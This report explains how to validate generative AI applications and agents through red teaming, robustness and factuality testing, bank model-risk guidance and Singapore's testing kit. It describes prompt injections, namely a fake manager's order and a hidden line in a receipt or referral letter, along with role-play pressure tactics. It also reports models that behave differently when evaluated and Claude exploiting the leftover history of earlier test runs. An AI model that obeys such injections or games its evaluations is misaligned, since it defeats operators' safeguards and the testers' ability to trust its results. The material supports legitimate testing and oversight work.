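# Validating generative AI and agents: red teaming, robustness tests and factuality evaluation

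## What a validation team tests, and why generative systems are harder to test

Validation means checking, with evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. The validators should preferably not be the people who built the system, an arrangement that banks call independent challenge. They usually follow a validation playbook, a written procedure that sets out which tests to run, how to score them, what counts as a pass and what to record.

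Generative AI systems produce text, images or code in response to a request. Many of those that organisations now offer to customers and staff contain a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Customers rarely use the model on its own. The validation team therefore has to judge the application they use, which combines the model with its instructions, its filters, the documents it can search and any tools it can operate.

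A Canadian small claims case shows what can go wrong. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so it is unclear whether it used a language model. Either way, a tester who compared the answer with the linked page would have found the error.

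### Validation, verification and monitoring

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting a standard that would standardize the vocabulary of AI testing. NIST's *Outline* (2025) uses "evaluation" as the general term and treats verification and validation as evaluations with different goals. Verification checks whether a system meets the specification its builders received, and validation checks whether it meets the requirements of its intended use. Both definitions come from ISO 9000, the international standard on quality management. Testing is a method of evaluation that measures defined characteristics by a repeatable procedure. Other methods include user interviews and surveys. NIST lists the document as a draft outline, so the wording may still change.

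Suppose a software firm builds a chatbot whose specification requires every answer to come from the policy file the client supplies. The chatbot passes the firm's tests. If the client supplied last year's file, the chatbot still meets its specification but gives customers wrong answers. Validation, as NIST points out, requires knowledge of the use, the context and the organisation's own needs, so a supplier's test results alone cannot validate the system for the buyer.

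Monitoring starts once the system is at least partly in operation. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The report gives two reasons why testing before release cannot replace monitoring. Most such testing happens in controlled environments that leave out the variety of real use, and some models can detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in service. But *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes monitoring as reactive because problems reach users before the team knows about them.

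### A refund chatbot under three kinds of test

An invented online shoe shop gives full refunds on unworn shoes within 30 days of delivery, but only store credit for shoes bought in a sale. Its chatbot searches the policy pages, passes the relevant passages to a language model and returns the model's answer to the customer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Before launch, a validation team might run the following tests.

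| Kind of test | Input | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | A customer asks about unworn, full-price shoes that arrived 20 days ago | A full refund is available, and the policy page supports every claim in the answer |
| Factuality | A customer asks who pays for a cobbler's repair, on which the policy is silent | The chatbot gives no invented rule and refers the customer to staff |
| Robustness | The question about the 20-day-old shoes, with misspellings, in slang or in a different order | The same refund, on the same terms |
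| Red teaming | A user claims to be the store manager and orders the chatbot to waive the 30-day limit | The limit stands |
| Red teaming | A customer uploads a receipt with a hidden line of text that orders approval of any refund | The hidden line has no effect |

Factuality covers two properties, and an answer can have one without the other. An answer is factually accurate if it agrees with the facts or with a reference answer. It is grounded if the source documents support every claim in it, whether or not those documents are right. An answer drawn faithfully from an outdated policy page is grounded but inaccurate. If the search returned only a page about shoe care and the system still gave the right deadline, its answer is accurate but not grounded.

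Much of the vocabulary for such failures comes from the Generative AI Profile in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). This voluntary companion document describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens and suggests actions to manage them. It uses "confabulation" for the confident presentation of false content, which most people call hallucination, and "value chain and component integration" for the risks of third-party components whose origins a buyer cannot trace.

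Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs or conditions change in ways that should not alter the right result. A sensible team also tests changes that *should* alter it. If the shoes arrived 40 days ago instead of 20, the right answer changes from a refund to no refund. A chatbot that offers a refund in both cases isn't applying the return deadline, even though it passed the misspelling test.

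The cases in the table could all go into a benchmark, a fixed set of inputs with a fixed way of scoring the outputs. In red teaming, the tester also adapts to the system's responses. If the chatbot rejects the false manager, the tester may try a hard-luck story over ten messages, or ask for the refund as part of a role-play. The manager's order and the hidden line on the receipt are both prompt injections, text meant to replace the system's instructions, whether a user types it or plants it in material that the system reads. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends benchmarks for foreseeable risks and red teaming for blind spots and long conversations. Its definition of red teaming includes harmless but confusing prompts and excludes attacks on the surrounding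 computer systems, which are what security specialists usually mean by the term. A reader told that a product was red-teamed should therefore check which kind of testing was done.

### Why ordinary software tests fall short

A conventional unit test feeds a fixed input to one small piece of a program and compares the result with the one correct output. If the code has not changed, a test that passed yesterday is good evidence that the code still works today. The shoe shop still needs such tests, such as one that checks whether its refund form counts 30 days correctly, and IMDA presents its methods as a complement to unit, integration and system testing. But four features of generative systems make the conventional approach less effective.

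First, Rao and colleagues note that an AI system may behave in subtly or even vastly different ways under the same input conditions, so one correct answer to the question about the shoes is weak evidence of reliability. Anthropic calculates that a system that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The team therefore has to measure consistency, meaning how often repeated runs on the same input give the same result, and report a rate where a conventional tester would report a pass.

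Generative systems are also harder to test because a question can have many acceptable answers. A chatbot asked about a return deadline can name the last day, quote the 30-day rule or explain both in a friendly paragraph, and all three answers may be right. A test program therefore has no single expected output to compare the answer against.

Customers can also type anything, in any order, so a team can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Rare failures are particularly hard to find. IMDA estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts for each category of risk, which looks too low. If each prompt independently has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* prompts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 0.0001, 10,000 prompts give a chance of about 63%, and reaching 99.99% takes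 about 92,000. The corrected figure strengthens the guide's conclusion that brute-force testing may be impractical.

Finally, the system can change without any action by its owner. The shop probably rents its model from a supplier, who may update or replace it, and the new version may handle the same instructions differently. NIST likewise describes evaluation results as time-bound, because the environment around a system changes and some AI systems evolve in use. A test record that omits the model's version and the test date is of little use six months later.

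NIST concludes that evaluators will often have to rely on probabilistic findings, and that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models. A team can still set a pass threshold before it sees the results and show, with stated uncertainty, whether the system meets it.

### The whole application and its parts

Output testing treats the application as a black box. The team leaves every filter and instruction in place, sends the kinds of inputs a customer would send, and judges the responses. Component testing examines the application's parts, which IMDA lists as the input filter, the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), the external knowledge base with its search step, the model, and the output filter. A tester can test a component in isolation, or remove it and observe how the application's performance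 changes.

Suppose the shoe chatbot keeps offering cash refunds on sale items. Output tests reveal the error but not its cause, so the tester checks what the search step retrieved. If the passage on store credit never reached the model, the fault is in the search. Otherwise, it is in the model or its instructions. Filters can also make the chatbot too restrictive. One that removes personal data might strip out order numbers, so that the chatbot turns away customers with ordinary questions. The tester could expose this quickly by running a test with the filter off.

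Component tests are useful even when the answers look fine. IMDA gives the example of an application that answers correctly despite retrieving irrelevant documents. This could easily happen in the shoe shop, because a 30-day limit is common and a model may reproduce it from its training text alone. The chatbot would then pass every output test until the shop shortened the limit to 14 days.

A team can learn only so much from testing a system's components separately. NIST warns that the components of AI systems influence each other in ways that are hard to reason about, so a system can fail even if each component is sound. The buyer may also lack access to the most important component, the supplier's model. Testing only the model is also a mistake, because an organisation that defines security as a property of the model will get findings that leave out its infrastructure and so don't describe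 the security of the system. A team therefore has to base its release decision on output tests, and use component tests to explain failures and to identify tests the system passed by luck.

### Scoring the answers

Each answer has to be scored as acceptable or not. The cheapest scorer is a fixed rule in code, such as a search for the phrase "30 days". It always scores the same answer the same way, but it doesn't take meaning into account. It fails a correct answer that gives the last date for a return instead, and it passes the sentence "We do not give refunds within 30 days." Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, in part because the scorer marked "96.12" wrong when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After the team fixed the scoring and the task descriptions and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%, so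 the original 42% was a poor measure of the model's ability.

An LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's outputs against written criteria, can handle paraphrase and tone. Its main weakness is that it is also an unreliable language model. IMDA lists inconsistent verdicts across runs, a bias towards longer outputs and the same lack of nuance that the test is meant to detect. A team therefore has to measure the judge's errors before trusting its scores. Anthropic suggests two easy precautions: letting the judge return "Unknown" when it lacks the information, and having it score each quality separately.

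Teams use human experts' judgments as the standard for checking other scorers. But human experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree, especially on subjective questions such as whether a reply was offensive. Anthropic recommends using rules where possible, LLM judges where necessary, and human review in moderation to check both. The shoe shop might use a rule to check that any date in the answer is correct, an LLM judge to decide whether the policy page supports each claim, and an employee from the returns desk to re-mark a sample of the judge's verdicts.

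### When the chatbot can act

Now suppose the shop connects the chatbot to its order database and payment system so it can issue refunds itself. This makes the chatbot an agent, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools. Its text is no longer a sufficient record of what happened, because it can write "Your refund is on its way" without issuing a refund, or issue two refunds and report only one. Anthropic therefore separates the transcript of a test run from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For a flight-booking agent, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

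Anthropic's guide includes a worked example similar to the shoe shop's. A frustrated customer wants a refund, and several scorers examine the same run. One checks that the records show a resolved support ticket and a processed refund. Another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less and sent a confirmation. An LLM judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its reply on the policy it had looked up. The conversation may take no more than ten turns.

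A validation team has to judge how far to score the steps an agent takes as well as its result. Anthropic's guide advises against requiring a particular sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. That is reasonable for a coding task, but less so where a step is itself a safeguard. A refund to the right person without an identity check is still a failure, and Anthropic's own example makes the check compulsory. The guide also describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written. Anthropic considers the model's solution better for the customer, but an airline's validation team might well still count it as a failure.

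Side effects need their own checks, because a refund can succeed while the agent also alters another customer's order. A tester has to compare all the records before and after the run, including those that should not have changed. Each run also needs a clean copy of the environment. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic observed Claude gaining an unfair advantage by examining the history of earlier attempts left in the files. The copy also has to be disconnected from the live payment system, or test refunds will pay out the shop's real money.

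## Bank model validation, and the 2026 guidance that leaves generative AI out

US banks had a routine for validating models long before they had chatbots. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk management, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The guidance covered quantitative models, such as a formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. Model risk is the risk that a bank loses money or makes a bad decision because a model is wrong or is used for the wrong purpose.

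On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the letter with a shorter one. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, keeps the main parts of the routine but excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks must now decide whether to validate these systems in the same way. That decision depends largely on how well the routine works for a rented language model whose training data and weights (the numbers learned in training) the bank cannot inspect.

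### The routine, applied to a purchased model

A hypothetical bank uses two systems. One is a credit model that the bank built itself to estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year. The other is a mortgage assistant, a chatbot that runs on a supplier's language model and answers customers' questions about fees.

The routine starts with an inventory, a register of the models that the bank uses or is developing. Under SR 26-2, an effective inventory holds enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all of them together, since several models may share the same data or assumptions. The credit model needs one entry. The supplier's language model may also power an email summariser and a coding aid, and each use has its own risks, so the bank should give each application an entry and record which model it runs on. If the supplier's model has a fault, the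 bank then knows which applications to check. The bank can do this for purchased models too, but only if it knows that the tool is there. The American Banker column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether banks' inventories include browser extensions and staff members' personal AI accounts.

"Effective challenge" is the critical analysis of a model by objective experts who can get it changed. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two letters, SR 11-7 made it depend on "incentives, competence, and influence", while SR 26-2 calls for expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. A challenger at the bank who finds a flaw in the credit model can send it back to its developers, but can't make the supplier retrain its language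 model. The bank can still rewrite the assistant's instructions, correct its documents or restrict its use. It can also refuse to buy the assistant, but only until it signs the contract, so the challenge has to start before the purchase.

A review of conceptual soundness examines a model's design, assumptions, data and developer testing. Validators of the credit model can ask why the developers left out loans from 2020 and whether income affects the estimate in a sensible way. They can ask a language model's supplier similar questions but cannot check the answers against the data. SR 26-2 states that other assessments, such as interpretability measures and benchmarking against other models, may be more practical than a review of theory. Interpretability methods that look inside a model require its weights, so a bank without them is left with benchmarking. It can put the same mortgage questions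 to several rival models and compare the answers. The supplier's system card, its published report on the model's tests and weaknesses, may add evidence that the bank cannot easily reproduce.

Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, advises banks to document what they control, such as their prompts and any data they used to adapt the model, and not to try to audit the supplier's model. He considers retrieval-augmented systems better suited to traditional validation, because the source documents narrow the task. The mortgage assistant is one of these systems, and the bank's validators can read every page it searches, but they still cannot explain why the model misstates a fee when it has been given the correct page.

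Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. Suppose the credit model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, so the bank expected 200 defaults. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 14, so 260 defaults would be more than four standard deviations too many and unlikely to be bad luck. But borrowers tend to default together in a recession, so the validators would also check whether the economy explained the excess.

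The mortgage assistant doesn't predict anything, so validators cannot judge it by later events. They have to write reference answers from the fee schedule and check each claim in the assistant's replies against them. Validators can test the credit model on borrowers whose records the developers never used, but the language model's training data is hidden, so they cannot tell whether it included a published test question. A model that has memorised the answer will look more capable than it is. The bank should therefore write its own questions or take them from unpublished records, such as customers' past enquiries.

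Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change, or when the supplier of a rented model updates it. Breeden, who runs an analytics company and presides over an association of model risk managers, argues that monitoring must replace pre-release validation as the main control, because language models can respond unexpectedly to unusual inputs. He proposes that staff write a list of statements that should be true of any compliant message. An LLM judge would check a sample of an AI assistant's messages against each statement and refer any doubtful messages to a person. The judge may share the assistant's biases, but Breeden attributes this mostly to vague instructions, such as asking whether a message is "ethical".

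He also wants banks to set limits in advance at which they will disconnect the system, and to have a substitute ready. A call centre that plans to fall back on human agents needs trained people available on the day the chatbot is disconnected. For most banks, keeping those people available would reduce the staffing savings that helped justify the chatbot.

### What goes into the validation report

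Validators record all this in a written report, which the bank uses to decide whether to use the system. SR 26-2 has no template for the report, but its passages on validation, documentation and vendor products suggest most of the contents. A report on the mortgage assistant might contain the following entries (all figures are invented).

| Part of the report | Entry for the mortgage assistant |
|---|---|
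| Purpose and limits | Answers customers' questions about published mortgage fees; gives no advice on which loan to choose |
| Version | Supplier, model version, system prompt, date of the fee schedule, dates of the tests |
| Design and assumptions | Searches the fee schedule before answering; assumes that the schedule is complete |
| Changes to the vendor's product | Instructions and filters that the bank added, the reason for each and its effect on the test results |
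| Test and threshold | 500 questions from call-centre records; no more than 1% of answers may misstate a fee |
| Result | 14 answers (2.8%) misstated a fee, nine of them on early repayment |
| Limitations | Training data unknown; all test questions in English |
| Findings and responses | Engineers to correct the search for early-repayment fees; named owner and deadline |
| Decision | Call-centre staff may use the assistant if they check its answers; no customer access until it passes a new test |
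| Monitoring | 200 answers sampled each week; full retest after any change of model; a stated error rate at which the bank switches the assistant off |

The assistant in this example failed its test, but the bank still found a use for it. SR 26-2 describes similar controls for when a bank urgently needs a system before validation is complete. The bank can limit the system's use, monitor it more closely and tell the people concerned about its limitations. According to the letter, material risk can remain even after rigorous validation, so a report that only declares a system "validated" is incomplete.

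For a purchased model, the row on limitations deserves more attention than it usually gets. Validators of the credit model could trace a cluster of errors to a variable in the formula and correct it. The mortgage team can see that most of the errors involve early repayment and can fix the search, but if the fault is in the language model, they can only work around it. They should report that the fault remains, because the next version of the model may fail on a different subject.

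### What SR 26-2 changed

A footnote to the definition of a model calls generative and agentic AI models "novel and rapidly evolving" and continues, "As such, they are not within the scope of this guidance." The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the letter to national banks, repeats the wording in its main text.

According to the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should still guide its choice of controls for any system the guidance does not cover. Under an earlier footnote, supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. For example, a chatbot that misquotes loan fees could break consumer law whether or not it counts as a model.

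SR 26-2 is also non-binding for the models it covers. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The exclusion therefore removed generative AI from a set of recommendations without changing banks' legal obligations. In practice, SR 11-7 had more force than its status as guidance suggested. Orrick notes that it led to heavy compliance spending and that, according to industry feedback and the OCC's recent comments, it was applied more prescriptively than the agencies intended.

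SR 26-2 is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas SR 11-7 was most relevant to those with at least $1 billion. SR 11-7 dealt at length with validators' pay and separate reporting lines. SR 26-2 says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure. That gives a small team more freedom, but a validator whose bonus depends on the product's launch has a reason to be less rigorous.

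The new definition of a model covers complex methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. An assistant that replies in sentences would fit this definition poorly even without the footnote. The footnote matters more for a language model that scores loan applications. Such a model would produce quantitative estimates with serious consequences for customers, yet the guidance would not cover it, even though it would cover a conventional machine-learning model doing the same job.

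In April the OCC said that the agencies planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Regulators use such requests to collect views before deciding whether to act. The agencies had apparently not issued it by early December 2026. The FDIC did publish a request that mentions agentic AI, but it concerns the agency's examinations of banks' information technology, as FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports.

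In November, the OCC acted on its own and announced a framework for its bank examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the US government's current term for AI. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that uses with higher consequences may warrant more independent validation. It classifies risk by the consequences of failure, the system's authority and the degree of human oversight. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. These criteria are a better basis for deciding how much to test than SR 26-2's division by type of technology.

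Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that, under the OCC's framework, some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems, though banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation for models that vary between runs or that a supplier keeps updating. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that, according to the framework, validating such models at a single point in time may be insufficient. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the framework also warns about invented statements on fees and rates, and puts customer communications that an agent initiates in the second-highest of four risk tiers. The framework does not bind banks, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework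 For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) points out that the text mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

### Whether banks should still validate

Many banks never validated their generative AI tools. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, an opinion article from the trade publication Risk.net, says that most avoided having to validate Microsoft's Copilot assistant by classifying it as a productivity tool. An unnamed head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net that "you cannot validate a foundation model", a general-purpose model that organisations adapt to many uses. On this view, SR 11-7 required something impossible, and its removal lets banks drop a formality that delayed useful tools. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance because it made room for responsible innovation.

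The opposite view also has support inside large banks. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were validating generative AI by default before the agencies withdrew SR 11-7. In a March 2026 paper, Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, argues that banks should classify both the generative system and the applications built on it as models, and validate them formally before deployment. He accepts that this validation cannot be as exhaustive as for a conventional model, but he thinks it is valuable because it identifies weaknesses that other controls then have to cover. Sharma writes that he based his recommendation on real-time testing, but he withheld the results as confidential.

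The head of AI is right about foundation models, but a bank validates a model for a stated use. It can measure how often its mortgage assistant misstates a fee, even though it can't show that a language model will answer every possible question correctly. Copilot is harder to validate because employees decide what to use it for after the bank has installed it. Sharma proposes a library of approved prompts that the bank has tested in advance. This would make validation feasible but remove much of the flexibility for which banks bought the tool.

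Sharma also calls human review "the single most important control" for risks such as hallucination. Breeden doubts that it works, citing psychological research showing that people who watch for rare failures become less alert and grow to rely on the automated answer. If he is right, human reviewers will protect customers less as the assistant improves. A bank could easily test this on its own staff by planting known errors among the answers they review and counting how many they catch. A validation report that relies on human review should include the result.

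Examiners' questions about AI are another reason to keep some form of validation. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report of June 2026, cites unnamed sources who said that AI came up in every bank examination and that supervisors were assessing it under existing frameworks, including model risk management. By October the three agencies were asking banks how they limit, monitor, audit and shut down AI agents, according to another Reuters report, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank can answer these questions more easily if it has tested its agents and kept the records than if it relied on the footnote.

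The case for keeping validation is therefore strong for systems that customers rely on or that can move money. It is weaker for a drafting aid whose output an employee will rewrite, where an inventory entry, a modest sample of checked outputs and a clear list of forbidden uses might be enough.

### Three published validations

Few banks publish their validation work, and the summaries of three studies that deal with it contain more about method than about results.

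The first concerns Ava, an animated assistant that talks to customers of the German bank Commerzbank. Commerzbank (2023) announced that it would build the avatar on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, so the underlying model is purchased. Finextra's *Commerzbank combines generative AI and avatar technology to create new digital assistant* reports that the bank released Ava to private and small-business customers after an 18-month project. In *Model validation of a generative-artificial-intelligence-based avatar for customer support in banking*, Gerhard, Gombert and colleagues use Ava as a case study for a validation framework. They argue that classical validation falls short because the model is opaque. Their framework combines testing before release with real-time monitoring, an assessment of risk scenarios and controls throughout the system's life. They use it to assess Ava against the principles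 of human oversight, fairness, transparency and reliability.

Gerhard and colleagues state that the approach "ensures" that Ava follows these principles, but their abstract gives no number of test conversations, pass mark or error rate to support this. The claim is also hard to reconcile with one of their main points, that generative systems from vendors carry higher residual risk (the risk that remains after controls are in place). The case is useful as a list of the work that a bank thought necessary for a customer-facing assistant, but a validator at another bank could not use it to decide what error rate to accept.

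*Managing the Model Risks of Generative AI Productivity Tools in Banking*, a conference abstract published by the University of Edinburgh's business school, describes a larger testing exercise. Gonis, Kalantzaki and colleagues, from Virgin Money and the consultancy PwC, tested tools that draft text, summarise documents and email threads, and answer questions about documents. They designed the method to comply with SS1/23, the UK's supervisory statement on model risk management. Language models generated artificial test data and scored the outputs, and subject experts reviewed the findings. The exercise covered more than a thousand outputs and nine qualities: accuracy, coverage, bias, toxicity, privacy, relevance, redundancy, robustness, and style and tone.

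This is the most detailed design of the three, and automation made its size practical. A thousand outputs is still a small sample for detecting rare errors. If 1,000 independent outputs contained no serious error, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. If the team had divided them equally among drafting, summarising and answering questions, the upper limit for each task would be about 0.9%. Language models also both set and mark the test, so an error that such models tend to overlook could go undetected at both stages. Expert review is the safeguard against this, but the abstract does not report the tools' scores or how often the experts disagreed with the automated scoring. Gonis and colleagues say that their analysis revealed strengths and inherent risks, but they do not say which tool had which.

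The third study is about sanctions screening, where mistakes can break the law. Banks compare customers and payments with lists of sanctioned people and organisations, and most of the resulting alerts are usually false, often because two people have similar names. *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management*, an article in the *Journal of Risk Model Validation*, presents a case study of a language model that reduces the number of alerts. The article extends the principles of SR 11-7 with three measures of how reliable the model's reasoning is: prompt variance, stability and alignment with human judgement.

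The abstract does not define prompt variance, but the general idea is to word the same request in different ways and measure how much the answer changes. Suppose a validator presents one alert in ten wordings, and the model recommends investigation in seven. If an investigation counts as 1 and a closed alert as 0, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25. The wording is then affecting a decision that should depend on the customer's details. Low variance is necessary but proves little by itself, since a model that closed every alert would have zero variance and miss every sanctioned customer. The comparison with human judgement can catch such a model if the human reviewers were right.

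According to the article's summary, generative AI improved precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be genuine, and made decisions easier to audit. But precision can rise even when the bank misses more sanctioned parties. If ten of 1,000 alerts are genuine, precision is 1%. If the model then closes 800 alerts, including two genuine ones, eight of the remaining 200 are genuine and precision rises to 4%, but the bank has let two sanctioned parties through. A validator would need to know how many genuine matches the model closed, and the summary includes neither that number nor the size of the gain in precision.

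## Singapore's Starter Kit: from a list of risks to a pass mark

The published summaries of banks' validation work give no error limit that another organisation could adopt. Singapore's Starter Kit, which IMDA released in January 2026, includes a procedure for setting one. A team identifies the risks that matter for its application, sets a threshold for each, tests the application, and compares the results with the thresholds. IMDA rules out a universal pass mark because a medical diagnosis tool has to be more accurate than a chatbot for general customer enquiries.

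The procedure is for text applications that are almost ready to launch, with their filters and other safeguards in place. The 2025 consultation draft covered four risks, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*. The final version adds a fifth, bias in decision making. IMDA has a separate framework for agents, which was updated with case studies in May 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*.

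### The pilot behind the guide

Much of the advice comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched in February 2025. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI, including banks, a hospital and an airport, worked with 16 specialist testing firms. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and could not be tested by the organisation that had built or deployed it. Twelve of the applications served the deployers' own staff, and twelve had a person checking the output.

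Inaccuracy was the most common concern, raised in 15 of the 17 cases. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use, such as the regulations on investment advice that apply to Standard Chartered's email generator, each came up in nine. Thirteen participants struggled to find or create suitable test data. Deciding what to test took so long that most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, though two ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many exercises needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

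These figures can help a team plan its budget, but not choose a pass mark. IMDA and the foundation did not ask for test results, so the pilot shows which methods participants found practical, but not which ones found the most failures. The programme that followed has the same limitation because, under the rules in IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, participants publish their methods, including how they decided what counted as a good result, but the results stay confidential.

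### Which risks matter for a medical chatbot

A team can rate every entry in a comprehensive risk framework for its own application, or start from what matters most to the organisation and the people the application affects. IMDA finds the first approach more reassuring when the stakes are high. The second is often faster, but the team may later have to explain why it left a risk out.

IMDA illustrates the next steps with a medical chatbot for internal use. The team first lists the chatbot's common uses, which are summarising a patient's medical history and giving triage advice on how urgently a patient needs care. It then checks each use against the five risks. Hallucination and inaccuracy matter for both uses, since a summary may omit a serious condition or invent one, and bad triage advice may lead to the wrong treatment. Bias in decision making matters for triage because the chatbot might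 systematically recommend a lower level of care for some groups of patients. IMDA ranks data leakage and adversarial prompts lower because the chatbot is internal. IMDA does not discuss undesirable content, which covers toxic, illegal or policy-breaking output, in this example.

Finally, the team decides which risks are material. A risk is usually material if bad output could damage the organisation's reputation, break the law, or affect people's safety or life opportunities. For a finer rating, the team can judge severity and likelihood separately. Severity is higher when the field is high-stakes, the people affected are vulnerable, the public can use the application, or a successful attack could spread to connected systems. Likelihood is higher when the task is more complex or users have more freedom in what they type. Fine-tuning, which means training the supplier's model further for a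 particular purpose, can also raise likelihood by weakening the model's safeguards. Human oversight lowers it, but less when the application produces more than people can check properly.

By these criteria, an error in triage is severe, because patients suffer the consequences even though only staff use the chatbot. Its likelihood depends largely on whether a nurse assesses the patient independently or merely confirms the chatbot's suggestion.

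The low ranking for data leakage is questionable. Hospital records are very sensitive, and most employees have no reason to read most of them. The AI Verify Foundation reports that testers in the pilot also red-teamed internal applications where a malicious insider could do serious harm. One firm tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot disclose confidential intellectual property. A referral letter from outside the hospital could also carry a prompt injection into the chatbot, even if no outsider can type into it. IMDA recommends a small test, as basic hygiene, even for risks that a team considers immaterial.

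The same steps produced a different ranking at CREX, a start-up whose platform turns hotels' invoices and electricity bills into reports on carbon emissions. Inaccuracy was again the main risk. But CREX also gave priority to manipulation, because someone might prompt the system to report zero emissions, and to leaks of its clients' data.

### Setting the pass mark

IMDA advises teams to set thresholds before testing. This makes them decide which failures they would accept before they have a result to defend.

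Some failures are unacceptable even once, and IMDA calls the thresholds for these "hard gates". If a benchmark covers illegal content, such as material that promotes terrorism, or a high-stakes subject such as self-harm, the application must pass every prompt. The team has to fix any failure and test again until there are none. A regulation can also set a hard gate at another level, for example by requiring 95% accuracy from a fraud-detection system.

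Hard gates are useful because an average can hide a serious error. The AI Verify Foundation notes that a wrong polyp count might invalidate an entire summary of a colonoscopy report. A standard completeness score could give that count the same weight as every other fact in the report.

Where no absolute limit exists, IMDA suggests that an application that takes over work from people should do it at least as well as they did. This is probably the best standard for triage, but a hospital that has never measured its nurses' error rate would have to test them on the same cases as the application. IMDA also suggests that an application should be at least as good as similar products on the market, which is difficult to check at present because most public leaderboards rank models rather than applications.

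The supplier's base model is another possible standard, since building an application should not make the model less safe, though it easily can. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) points out that instructions, retrieved documents and filters all significantly influence an application's safety. However, matching the base model is a low standard for a specialised task such as triage, for which the base model may never have been tested.

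The previous version of the application is often the easiest one to compare against, but small differences in score mean little. If the old version answered 190 of 200 prompts acceptably and the new one answers 188, the score has fallen by one percentage point. The standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points if the two results are independent, so the fall could easily be chance. The team would learn more by reading the answers where the two versions differ.

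If a team has no other basis for its pass mark, IMDA allows it to set one from a quick trial with part of the test set. This comes close to choosing the pass mark after seeing the results, so a careful team would leave the trial prompts out of the final test.

### A plan for the medical chatbot

IMDA does not turn its example into a test plan, but the rest of the guide supplies most of what a team would need to write one. A plan might look like this (the details and pass marks are invented).

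| Use and risk | Test set | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: missing or invented facts | 200 records from several specialties, with summaries that doctors have approved | At least as accurate and complete as junior doctors' summaries; no missed drug allergy |
| Triage: wrong advice | 200 cases of varying difficulty, including 40 emergencies, each run five times | At least as accurate as triage nurses; no emergency classed as routine |
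| Triage: bias | 100 pairs of cases that differ only in a characteristic that should not affect care | Same level of care in at least 98 pairs; doctors review every difference |
| Data leakage | 50 requests for records that the user has no right to see | No disclosure |
| Adversarial prompts | 50 attacks, some typed and some planted in referral letters | No attack changes the advice |

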